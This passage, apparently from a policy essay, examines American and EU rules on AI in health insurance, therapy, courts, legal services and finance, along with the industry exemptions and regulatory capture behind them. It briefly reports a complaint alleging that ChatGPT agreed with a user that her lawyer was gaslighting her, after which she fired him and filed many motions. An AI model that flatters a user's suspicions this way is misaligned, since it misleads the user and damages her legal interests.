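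The patient-safety case for California's law is easy to make, because an insurer saves money when it refuses to pay, and a sick person may give up before an appeal succeeds. The law leaves AI free to approve treatment and restricts only refusals, where mistakes hurt patients most. It is less clear that requiring a professional's signature protects patients. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with the help of a program that compared diagnoses with treatments. Cigna disputed the account and said the program wasn't AI. Either way, requiring a doctor to decide achieves little if the doctor only clicks a button, and California set no minimum time for the review.

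Accusing the association of protecting its members' income would not be very convincing here, although doctors do earn money from treatments that insurers approve. California already reserved such refusals of coverage for licensed professionals before insurers had AI, so the law mostly stops software from getting round an old rule and creates little new work for anyone. Patients and their doctors both lose when an insurer wrongly refuses to pay. People who pay premiums have different interests, because their premiums may rise if insurers approve treatments that do no good.

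Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, from August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for notes, billing and scheduling, but may not let it talk to clients as a therapist would, detect their emotions, or write treatment plans that no professional has reviewed. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The Act doesn't cover religious counselling, peer support or self-help material that makes no claim to be therapy.

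There are good reasons for concern about AI therapy. At a meeting of FDA advisers in 2025, William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, and cited a study in which nearly a quarter of people who use language models had used one for their mental health. People in a crisis are badly placed to judge the advice they get, and Arrow thought this kind of gap in knowledge justified licensing doctors. Therapists can lose their licences for harming clients, but a chatbot company usually has no licence, and HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, often doesn't cover it.

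But the charge that the law protects professionals' incomes is stronger in Illinois than in California. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members include therapists, backed the bill, and the state's licensing department said it would protect the jobs of mental health providers as well as patients. The Act allows the uses of AI that save therapists time and bans the use that competes with them. However, it also bars therapists from some uses of AI, such as detecting emotions, and a purely self-interested profession is unlikely to have asked for that.

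The bigger difficulty is that the ban applies however well the software works. A person who wants to practise therapy can train and take an exam, but software can't get a licence. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot for mental health, with 210 adults. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in those who used Therabot, considerably more than in those on a waiting list. The trial doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, and staff monitored the conversations for signs of danger. But a waiting list is a realistic comparison for many Americans, since more than 100 million live in areas that the federal government classes as short of mental health professionals.

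Utah chose a lighter approach the same year. It requires companies that offer mental health chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI, and it limits advertising and the sale of what users reveal. These rules address deception and privacy but do little about bad advice. Illinois could address bad advice and still allow proven products by exempting those that the FDA has authorised to treat a mental illness. No generative chatbot would qualify today, so therapists would lose nothing until a company had proved that its software worked. If their professional bodies opposed even that exemption, it would be hard to believe that patient safety was their only concern.

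## Do lawyers and courts need AI rules of their own?

Like doctors and therapists, many American lawyers want limits on AI that competes with them. They argue that legal advice is unlike other services because clients tell their lawyers secrets, lawyers owe duties that software companies don't, and a bad answer can lead to someone losing their home. Courts argue instead that judges must be independent, so nobody outside the court should influence how they decide cases. People sometimes merge the two arguments into a claim that law is special, but the arguments depend on different facts.

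### How the AI Act treats courts

Point 8 of Annex III to the AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if judges, or people working for them, are meant to use it to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. The same goes for arbitration and similar procedures if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Recital 61 cites the risks of bias, error and opacity, and says that AI may support judges but the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity".

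The entry leaves out purely ancillary administrative work, such as removing names from judgments before publication. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples from both sides of the line:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Drafting a judgment from the case file | Correcting the style of a judgment that a judge has written |
| Choosing precedents that fit the facts and suggesting how they apply | Searching a database of cases by keyword |
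| Recommending whether a claim is admissible | Sorting claims by type, such as contract or inheritance |
| Summarising the key arguments in a hearing | Transcribing the hearing |

Some of these results are easier to defend than others. The Commission accepts that errors in a transcript may affect fundamental rights, but it leaves out transcription software because its purpose is only to record what people said. If the software drops the word "not" from a witness's answer, the judge may never find out, whereas a judge who reads a judgment drafted by software at least knows to check it. The Commission also leaves out software that assigns cases to judges by workload and specialisation. The choice of judge can affect the result of a case, so judicial independence seems to be a reason to check that software carefully.

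The entry covers tools for judges but not for lawyers. A law firm can therefore use a research program that would be classed as high-risk in a court. The distinction is reasonable because a judge's decision binds people, while the other side can answer a lawyer's brief.

### What independence justifies

The Act limits who may supervise courts. Under Article 74, in the European Commission's current text, each country must give the job to its data protection authority or to a body that meets similar conditions. Supervision must not interfere with courts "when acting in their judicial capacity". The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees AI in the EU's own institutions, cannot supervise the EU's Court of Justice when the court is judging cases. National courts can also decide whether to use AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Digitalisation of Judicial Cooperation* (Entcheva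 and Mazilescu, 2024). In 2023, courts and prosecutors in six EU countries were using some AI in their core work.

This narrow exemption fits its purpose, which is to protect judges' independence. An inspector can ask a company how it tested its software for drafting judgments, but can't ask a judge why she accepted a draft in a pending case, because only the second question puts pressure on the judge. Independence may even justify stricter duties for the company. If a justice ministry bought one drafting tool for every judge in the country and chose its settings, it could influence thousands of rulings without contacting a single judge.

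Courts are vulnerable to judges who use AI carelessly. In July 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told the Senate that staff members had used ChatGPT and Perplexity. Lawyers in the cases had noticed the mistakes, but someone without a lawyer might not have. Courts mostly try to deal with this problem themselves. In November 2026, the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) created an 18-member committee on AI to develop safeguards and ethical standards for the state's courts. Its members include judges, lawyers and people who work for legal technology companies. Writing their own rules keeps courts independent, but it leaves the public dependent on judges to expose and correct other judges' mistakes.

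### Rule 707 and machine-generated evidence

American federal courts also largely write their own rules of evidence. Committees of judges and lawyers draft the rules, the Supreme Court adopts them, and Congress can block them. Under Rule 702, an expert witness must use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the facts. The rule was written for opinions that come from experts, but a police technician can now put a photograph into a face recognition program and tell the jury whom it matched. The defence cannot question the program, and the technician may not know how it works.

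By Lessig's test, this is a good case for a special rule, because the old rule relied on a fact that no longer holds. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives a more extreme example in an article whose summary appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty, but he thinks the existing rules otherwise mostly work.

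In 2025 the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's tests to machine-generated evidence that no expert presents. The committee voted 8 to 1 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. It then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026).

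Lawyers disagreed in their comments on the proposal. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The Department of Justice, which prosecutes federal crimes, said Rule 702 already covered such evidence and the problem was speculative. The American Bar Association, the country's largest lawyers' organisation, called the proposal redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). An association of trial lawyers feared the proposal would also cover ordinary evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others worried that poorer litigants couldn't afford the experts.

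A witness at a January hearing had searched for cases in which someone offered the conclusions of generative AI without an expert and found none (US Courts, 2026). That supports waiting to make rules for generative AI, but we can infer little from it about face recognition, which police have used for much longer.

In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to recommend the rule for now, but its report (2026) includes a redraft that would answer several of the objections. The redraft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything machine-generated. It normally requires an expert, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof that the system is reliable, and the other side must have fair notice.

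The committee is also studying the separate problem of deepfakes, fake AI recordings presented as real. These seem rare in court so far. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges in one survey had faced a dispute over deepfake evidence. The committee planned a symposium for October 2026 on whether it needs either rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, Rule 707 is more than three years from taking effect, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May. Until then, defendants will have to rely on individual judges to notice the gap and address it.

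### What lawyers owe their clients

Lawyers already have rules about confidentiality, competence and honesty to courts. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, applies these rules to generative AI without proposing new ones. Lawyers must understand roughly what their tools can and can't do, and check the output as thoroughly as the task requires. They need a client's informed consent before putting the client's confidential information into a system that learns from what users type, and a standard sentence in the contract isn't enough. A lawyer who bills by the hour and drafts a document in 15 minutes with AI may charge for those 15 minutes and the time spent checking it, but not for the hours it would have taken without AI.

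A chatbot company owes its users few of the duties a lawyer owes clients. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant's conversations with Anthropic's Claude about his case were not privileged, so prosecutors could use them. Someone who tells a chatbot what they did, as they would tell a lawyer, may be creating evidence against themselves. The ruling is the profession's strongest evidence that legal advice from software is different, though lawmakers could also respond by extending the privilege to chatbot conversations.

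Lawyers' record with AI is mixed. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI, such as cases that don't exist. By the end of 2025 it held more than 500 decisions from around the world, a large share of them involving people without lawyers. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were false. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers at a large firm from a case and referred them to the state bar, writing that fines weren't deterring others.

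These cases show that a licence doesn't prevent careless work, but also that the profession's rules make it possible to identify and punish the person responsible. The number of cases is hard to interpret without knowing how many filings used AI and were accurate.

Tests of the tools are more encouraging. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, compared ChatGPT and three specialised legal products with lawyers on 200 legal research questions. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% and the lawyers 69%. The specialised products were better than ChatGPT at citing authoritative sources. In a randomised trial published by Schwarcz and colleagues in 2025, 127 law students did six legal tasks with a specialised tool, with a general reasoning model or without AI. Both tools made the students much faster on most tasks. The general model increased the amount of invented material,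 but the specialised one, which draws on a legal database, did not. AI models have improved a lot since that trial.

These results don't show how good the advice is for someone without a lawyer. Vals AI used well-formed questions, while a tenant facing eviction may not know which facts matter and may leave out the one that decides the case. A lawyer would ask for that fact, and a chatbot may too, but researchers would have to test chatbots with ordinary people to find out how reliably they ask.

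### Unauthorised practice and chatbots

Every American state restricts who may practise law. Definitions vary, but in general anyone may publish legal information, while only a lawyer may apply the law to another person's situation. People may represent themselves.

Limits on who may practice law haven't always existed. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, writes that in the decades after the Revolution many states let almost anyone represent someone else in court. Indiana's 1851 constitution gave this right to every voter. Illinois was stricter, and in 1841 its supreme court explained its licensing law as protecting clients from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Lawyers faced stronger competition when companies began to do legal work in the late 1800s, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services.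 A licensing law can therefore protect clients and also keep out competitors, which is a form of regulatory capture.

In 1999 a federal court in Texas banned Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people write wills and contracts, because it went beyond general information. Within months, the Texas legislature changed the law to allow such software if it clearly states that it isn't a substitute for a lawyer's advice.

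In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used consumer protection law against DoNotPay, which advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC accused the company of deceiving customers, saying it had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had employed no lawyers to check. The final order, which the FTC approved in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and tell subscribers from 2021 to 2023 about the settlement. It also bars the company from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence.

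The FTC used its ordinary power over deceptive practices and needed no special law for legal services. Its order also allows for better software, since a company may advertise its product as equal to a lawyer if it can prove the claim. Proof of quality makes no difference under the licensing laws or Illinois's ban on AI therapy.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life asked a federal court in Chicago to apply Illinois's licensing law for lawyers to ChatGPT. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim with the company, and her lawyer told her that she couldn't reopen it. She then uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, according to the insurer's complaint as described in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. ChatGPT agreed with her. She fired the lawyer and used the chatbot to write 21 motions and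 then a new lawsuit. Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, practising law without a licence and abusing the legal process. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT isn't a lawyer and doesn't practise law, as The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) reported. OpenAI called ChatGPT a helpful tool that improves access to justice, and argued that a program that predicts text can't knowingly encourage anyone to break an agreement. Nippon answered that a company is responsible for the tool it makes.

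Kalish thinks OpenAI is inconsistent in claiming that ChatGPT helps people with legal problems but doesn't practise law. The two claims are compatible, since a law book is useful without practising law. But a law book can't respond to a letter from someone's lawyer by telling them that the lawyer is misleading them. Law360 reported that OpenAI's policies forbid using ChatGPT for legal advice without a licensed professional, which is also in tension with the argument about access to justice.

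Nippon's case also has weaknesses. It relied on the older Illinois law, written for unlicensed individuals, rather than the 1917 ban on corporations practising law, which looks like a better fit. Licensing laws exist mainly to protect the person who receives the advice, but Nippon was her opponent, and it is complaining about having to answer dozens of pointless filings. Judges can already penalise such filings, whether a person or an AI wrote them, though a fine does little to deter someone with no money.

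The problem for courts may grow. Two recent studies that Kalish cites found signs of AI writing in over 18% of filings by people who represent themselves, and the share has risen every year since ChatGPT appeared. Some of those filings will be better than what their authors would have written without AI. The case was still pending in October 2026.

### State bills

State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*. New York's Senate Bill S7263 covers law, medicine and other licensed professions. StateScoop reported that it would bar chatbots from giving any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would amount to unlicensed practice if a person gave it, and that it would let users sue.

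Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot would be liable for actual damages from a violation, plus legal fees if it was wilful, but companies that only license the underlying technology to others would not be liable. A notice that the chatbot isn't human wouldn't remove liability, so New York would be much stricter than Texas was about software in 1999.

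The official summary of New York's S07263 describes it as a bill about chatbots that impersonate professionals. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) accepts that a chatbot which invents a bar number is dangerous, but objects that the bill covers far more than impersonation and doesn't make clear to courts where information ends and professional practice begins. Companies that are unsure what the bill allows will probably refuse more questions than they need to, including a tenant's question about how long she has to answer an eviction notice. However, an operator would owe no damages if its chatbot's advice caused no loss, so the bill would work less like a ban for companies with accurate chatbots. It passed a committee by 6 votes to 0 but went back on 5 June 2026 to the Senate Rules Committee, where LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025)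 lists it as pending.

A California AI bill that also applies to attorneys was awaiting the governor's decision in September, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). A profession makes a more convincing case for limiting other people's use of AI if it accepts duties for its own use.

### People who have no lawyer

Critics of the licensing laws say the laws deny cheap help to people who can't afford anything better. A 2015 study by the National Center for State Courts found that both sides had a lawyer in only 24% of civil cases. The Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal funding for legal aid, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems that substantially affected them, including evictions, debt claims and disputes over benefits. Not all of these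 problems need a lawyer, but for most of the people facing them, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a web search or no help at all.

Bar associations reply that bad advice can be worse than none. In immigration cases, for example, unlicensed advisers known as *notarios* have filed hopeless applications that brought their customers to the authorities' attention and got them deported. The customers couldn't judge the advice, and Arrow described the same gap in knowledge in medicine. Lawyers also point out that they must keep clients' secrets and avoid conflicts of interest, and can lose their licence. Some add that better-funded legal aid should give poor people lawyers rather than a cheaper substitute.

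The reply is strong where a single mistake can't be undone, as in deportation. It is weaker for a debt claim that the defendant would otherwise ignore, because a court will usually rule against someone who doesn't respond. More legal aid would be better than a chatbot for many people, but lawyers have asked for it for decades and the shortage is still very large.

In August 2020 Utah's supreme court opened a trial, usually called the sandbox, that let approved companies offer legal services the ordinary rules forbid, including services by non-lawyers and software. One participant, Rasa Legal, uses both non-lawyers and software to help people clear old criminal records. Companies had to report data on their services and on complaints, and the court's innovation office could suspend them.

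The office recorded very few complaints of harm among tens of thousands of services. Stanford researchers who studied Utah's reform and a related one in Arizona in 2022 also found no sign of substantial harm to consumers. They found that lawyers were still central to most of the companies, and that letting non-lawyers give advice seemed especially important for reaching people on low incomes.

This is good evidence that relaxing the rules would not quickly lead to widespread harm. It is weaker evidence that the advice was good, because someone who wrongly gave up a valid claim may never learn of the mistake and so won't complain. Most of the early services also relied on people, so the results don't transfer directly to a chatbot that answers millions of questions. Having independent lawyers review a random sample of answers would be a better check, and this is easier with a chatbot than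 with a human adviser because the company can keep every conversation.

The Utah court narrowed the trial in 2024. Applicants now have to show that they will reach people whom lawyers don't serve, and the number of participants has fallen sharply. Unlike most states, Utah still lets a software company get permission by showing that its service works.

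## How do American state laws exempt whole industries?

State bills on AI therapists and legal chatbots each concern a few professions, but in May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions about people. Its legislators therefore had to choose which industries to exempt. They gave banks, insurers and hospitals three different kinds of exemption, and two years later they rewrote all of them.

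### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI that was a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, loans, insurance, housing, health care, education, legal services and essential public services. It called these systems high-risk, a term the EU also uses but defines differently. Companies using them had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which means unlawfully treating or affecting people worse because of a characteristic such as race, sex or disability. They also had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year, and tell people about the AI before a decision. People who received an unfavourable decision could get the reasons, correct wrong data and appeal. Only the state attorney general could enforce the act.

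These were the main exemptions for particular industries:

| Who | What the act excused | Did other rules have to be equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and credit unions | Everything | Yes |
| Insurers | Everything | No, but a Colorado insurance law on algorithms had to apply to them |
| Health organisations under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law | AI recommendations that are not high-risk and that a professional must act on | No |
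| Companies whose system a federal agency such as the FDA had approved | That system | No |
| Companies whose system only followed a federal agency's standards | That system | Yes |
| Defence contractors | Work under the contract, except AI for hiring or housing decisions | No |

A bank qualified for Colorado's exemption if examiners inspected it under published rules or guidance on high-risk AI that were "substantially equivalent to or more stringent than" the state's own. At a minimum, those rules had to make the bank regularly audit its AI for discrimination and reduce any that the AI caused or that was foreseeable. The bank could judge equivalence itself, but had to prove it if the attorney general disagreed. Under the EU's later equivalence test, the Commission compares the rules in advance, one duty at a time.

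The exemption would have excused a bank only if someone was checking for the harm the act was meant to prevent. Few banks could probably have proved this by June 2026, when the act was due to take effect. By then, federal guidance defined the risk of bank models by its financial consequences, and the supervisor of national banks no longer checked for unintended discrimination.

Insurers were exempt if they were subject to a 2021 Colorado law that prohibits unfair discrimination through insurers' algorithms and outside consumer data. They didn't have to show equivalence, but that law is aimed at the same harm, so legislators had in effect made the comparison themselves. The exemption was still too broad. It applied even to kinds of insurance for which the state's insurance commissioner had not yet written any rules, and the first rules, in 2023, covered only life insurance. It also applied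 to the whole firm, so an insurer's software for ranking job applicants was exempt even though the 2021 law protects policyholders.

The health exemption in Colorado's AI act gave hospitals almost nothing, because it covered only recommendations that were not high-risk, and nearly all of the act's duties applied only to high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *Colorado’s Artificial Intelligence Act Impact on Healthcare Decisions* (2025) warned health companies that "blackbox" AI, which acts without a professional's decision, would not be exempt.

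Hospitals could benefit more from the exemption for approved systems. Colorado's duties didn't apply to a tumour-detection program that the FDA had cleared, even if the FDA hadn't checked it for discrimination. Companies' public summaries rarely mention such a check. Colorado was stricter with a system that followed federal standards but wasn't federally approved, exempting it only if those standards were equivalent to the act.

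### The 2026 replacement

The act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it "with noted reservations", according to Manatt's *CO Enacts “High-Risk” AI Law Regulating Deployers and Developers*. Attempts to amend it in the regular 2025 session failed, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the privacy group EPIC. In a special session that August, legislators moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a legal challenge was pending, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

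Colorado legislators introduced a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 1 May and had passed it by 9 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. These dates slightly understate the preparation, because several task forces had already worked on the problem. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the changes to a bipartisan committee's report. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

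The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty of care, the risk management programme and the yearly assessments for everyone. Companies must still tell people that they use AI in a decision. Within 30 days of a bad outcome they must explain the AI's role, and people can then ask to correct wrong data and have a person review the decision, though the review is required only as far as it is "commercially reasonable". Legislators made the general rule much smaller and changed the exemptions from it at the same time:

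- Banks lost their exemption. A bank that refuses a loan with the help of AI will have the same duties as a landlord who refuses a tenant. It can send a single notice for both federal credit law and the state act, but only if the notice meets the state's requirements too.
- Insurers are exempt only "in the practice of insurance", so their hiring software is now covered.
- Health organisations under HIPAA, and the contractors that work for them, are exempt from nearly all of the act except when they use AI to make employment decisions.
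- Medical devices that the FDA oversees are exempt, whether or not the FDA has cleared them.
- Legal services are no longer on the list of decisions that the act covers.

The bank provision is the best drafted of these. It applies an equivalence test to the one duty that overlaps with federal law, so the bank doesn't have to send a second letter and the applicant loses nothing. The act also excludes fraud prevention and anti-money-laundering controls, much as payment companies wanted in Brussels.

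The health exemption is much weaker because it depends on HIPAA, which protects the confidentiality of medical records but doesn't require a hospital to check whether its software gives lower priority to patients from one ethnic group. In place of the act's duties, a hospital must give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, which it can include in its ordinary paperwork. It must explain more fully only when AI helps decide who gets financial help such as discounted care. HIPAA also covers health insurers, so a company that uses AI to refuse payment for an operation is exempt, even though the act's definition of insurance decisions includes claims.

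Hospitals could reply, correctly, that anti-discrimination law still applies to them, and that a 2024 federal rule told health providers to look for discrimination in their decision tools. Legislators could have made the exemption depend on compliance with that rule, but they tied it to HIPAA instead, so hospitals are exempt because of the kind of organisation they are.

Lawyers may have benefited most, without any visible exemption. The 2024 act would have treated software as high-risk if it helped decide whether someone got legal help, or at what price. The 2026 act leaves legal services off its list of covered areas.

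It is easier to see which industries gained exemptions than which ones lobbied for them. Pressure against the act as a whole came from sources including the Trump administration, the lawsuit and what Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) calls "significant industry criticism". Holland & Knight (2026) counts the provisions for health organisations, insurers, creditors, schools and medical devices as protections that were missing or underdeveloped in 2024, which suggests that these industries considered the first version inadequate. Holland & Knight's description fits hospitals well, but banks already had a full exemption, which they could hardly use, and the new version replaced it with a small one that they can use.

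### Virginia and Texas

Virginia's legislature passed a bill much like Colorado's in early 2025. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March, partly because he thought existing laws on discrimination and privacy already protected consumers. This is the "already regulated" argument applied to the whole economy. Texas passed a narrower law in June 2025, which took effect in January 2026. It bans developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and an unequal effect alone isn't enough to prove intent.

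| State and sector | Type of exemption | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia (vetoed), banks | Whole firm | A regulator oversees the bank under published rules or guidance on high-risk AI |
| Virginia (vetoed), insurers | Whole firm | The insurance regulator can examine it under laws on unfair discrimination |
| Virginia (vetoed), health providers | Certain uses | A professional must act on the AI's recommendation, or the use is administrative |
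| Texas, banks | From the ban on discrimination | The bank has federal deposit insurance and obeys banking law |
| Texas, insurers | From the ban on discrimination, for insurance services | State law on unfair insurance practices applies |
| Texas, health providers | None | They must tell patients when they use AI in treatment |

Texas exempts banks from its AI law without requiring banking rules to be equivalent. A bank that obeys banking law satisfies the AI law too, whether or not any banking rule mentions AI. But loan applicants lose little protection, because the AI law's general rule on discrimination is weak. It prohibits only deliberate discrimination, which federal law already prohibits in lending.

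### Whole firms and kinds of data

The widest exemptions for American banks are in privacy law, not AI law. The federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) of 1999 lets customers stop a financial company from sharing their information with unrelated companies, with many exceptions, and requires the company to protect the data and explain its policies. State privacy laws usually go further, letting people see what a company holds about them, have it deleted and take it elsewhere. Many also let people refuse targeted advertising or automated profiling for important decisions, so an exemption from a privacy law can also exempt a company from rules on AI.

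The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *State Consumer Privacy Laws and the Monetization of Consumer Financial Data* (November 2024) compared 18 of these state laws and found that all of them had an exemption linked to the GLBA. California exempted only the data that the GLBA covers. The other 17 also exempted financial institutions themselves, and most of them added the institutions' affiliates. Minnesota and Oregon limited the exemption for institutions mainly to banks and credit unions. In the other 15 states it was much broader, because the GLBA's definition of a financial institution includes payday lenders, debt collectors, payment processors and credit reporting agencies.

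Imagine a woman worried about her debts reads several pages about bankruptcy on a bank's website. She doesn't have an account there and leaves without applying for anything. The bank records her device, her rough location and the pages she read, and wants to sell this information to an advertiser. A customer of the same bank reads the same pages.

| Whose browsing data? | Does the GLBA protect it? | In a state that exempts only GLBA data | In a state that exempts the whole bank |
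|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's | Yes, probably | Federal protection only | Federal protection only |
| The visitor's | Probably not | State law applies, so she can stop the sale | No protection from either law |

The CFPB notes that the federal rules under the GLBA count information from website cookies as protected financial information, so they cover the customer's browsing data. But the rules protect only people who get or apply for a financial product, and the visitor has done neither. State law would have protected her if she had read the same pages on a newspaper's website. An entity-level exemption therefore creates a gap wherever an exempt firm does something that the law for its industry doesn't cover.

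Some states exempt hospitals and health insurers entirely because HIPAA covers them, but HIPAA protects only patients' health information. Someone who looks up addiction treatment on a hospital's website and never becomes a patient may have no protection under state law or HIPAA.

### What the regulators found

The CFPB concluded that state privacy laws protect people less in their financial lives than in other areas, just as banks are building businesses around customers' data. Its examples include advertising platforms that Chase and PayPal launched using data on their customers' spending. The bureau asked states to consider narrowing the exemptions. It made this case under Rohit Chopra, whom President Trump dismissed as director three months later.

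Complaints to Connecticut's attorney general suggest that many people don't know who is exempt from the state's privacy law, since people complain only when they think a law protects them. In the office's first report on the law, in February 2024, at least six of 30 complaints were about companies with entity-level exemptions, according to JD Supra's *Bad Medicine*. In its latest report, released in February 2026, a third of complaints were about organisations that claimed broad exemptions, according to JD Supra's *2025 CTDPA Enforcement Report Issued*. Thirty complaints are too few to support a precise estimate, and some may have had no merit.

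The Connecticut Attorney General's office repeatedly asked legislators to limit the exemptions for GLBA and HIPAA organisations, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Office of the Attorney General Issues Annual Report on CTDPA Enforcement*. In June 2025 the state did so for finance, replacing its entity-level GLBA exemption with one for GLBA data. Kim (2025), in *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)*, explains that it made the change because payday lenders and car dealerships had been escaping a law that legislators meant to cover them. Banks, insurers and certain investment agents received new entity-level exemptions. The change took effect on 1 July 2026. Montana had already made a similar change, according to *Connecticut Privacy Act Amended*, an alert from RMAI, a trade association for the debt-buying industry.

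The same Connecticut law adds rules on automated decisions. People can now question the result of profiling and ask for the reason behind it, and companies must assess the impact of profiling they use for important decisions. Payday lenders are no longer exempt from these rules, but the information on a loan application is still exempt as GLBA data. The rules will therefore affect how these lenders profile website visitors much more than how they decide on loans.

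Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado senator who sponsored both of the state's AI acts, has repeatedly said he regrets the GLBA exemption in the state's privacy law, according to the privacy law blog Byte Back. That may be one reason his 2026 act has no general exemption for banks.

### The industries' case and the reply

Banks' most concrete complaint is about conflicting duties. A state may let a customer have her records deleted, while federal money-laundering rules make the bank keep them for five years. The bank can't obey both, and may break federal law if it chooses wrong. But a state can solve this problem with one sentence in its law. Colorado's 2024 act let every company comply with other laws regardless of the act, and its 2026 act never requires a disclosure that federal law prohibits. Congress also expected states to go further than the GLBA. The CFPB points out that a state law that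 protects people better than the GLBA generally doesn't count as inconsistent with it.

The industries' other main argument is that examiners already inspect them, and some work inside the largest banks all year. A second authority would ask for much of the same information and know less about banking. That supports letting a bank's own regulator enforce a state's rules, as Colorado's insurance commissioner does for insurers, but it doesn't support exempting banks from them. An examiner who checks a bank's loans and cash reserves has little reason to ask what happened to a website visitor's data.

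The argument about examiners supports Connecticut's distinction between banks and payday lenders, since a lender that nobody regularly inspects can't use inspections to justify an exemption. But it would better support a narrower exemption that covered banks only for the activities their examiners check.

Banks also object to following a different law in every state. Doing so does cost them money, especially small banks near a state border, but national retailers and employers face this cost too. The objection supports passing one federal law, not exempting banks from state laws.

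### Federal override

Many AI companies want Congress to override state AI laws altogether. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing them as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. It criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome laws. The order probably helped persuade Colorado to retreat from its ban, but as of December 2026 Congress has not overridden state AI laws.

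A federal override of state AI laws would affect unregulated businesses most. Colorado's hospitals would see little change, since they are already exempt from most of the 2026 act. Landlords and employers would no longer have to explain decisions that AI helped them make, though anti-discrimination law would still apply to them. Insurers might end up with more duties than landlords or employers, because Congress usually leaves insurance to the states and might well spare Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' algorithms. Insurers would then still have to test their pricing software for unfair discrimination, while landlords who scored tenants with similar programs would have no state AI duties.

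## How can regulatory capture be told from a good reason?

Hospitals, insurers and machine builders have all gained from special treatment in AI law, and the machine builders asked for theirs openly. An industry can ask for special treatment, get it and still be right. Regulatory capture requires more than that, because the industry's own action must have shifted the rule away from the public interest. Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1970s about how to tell when this has happened.

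### Industries that want regulation

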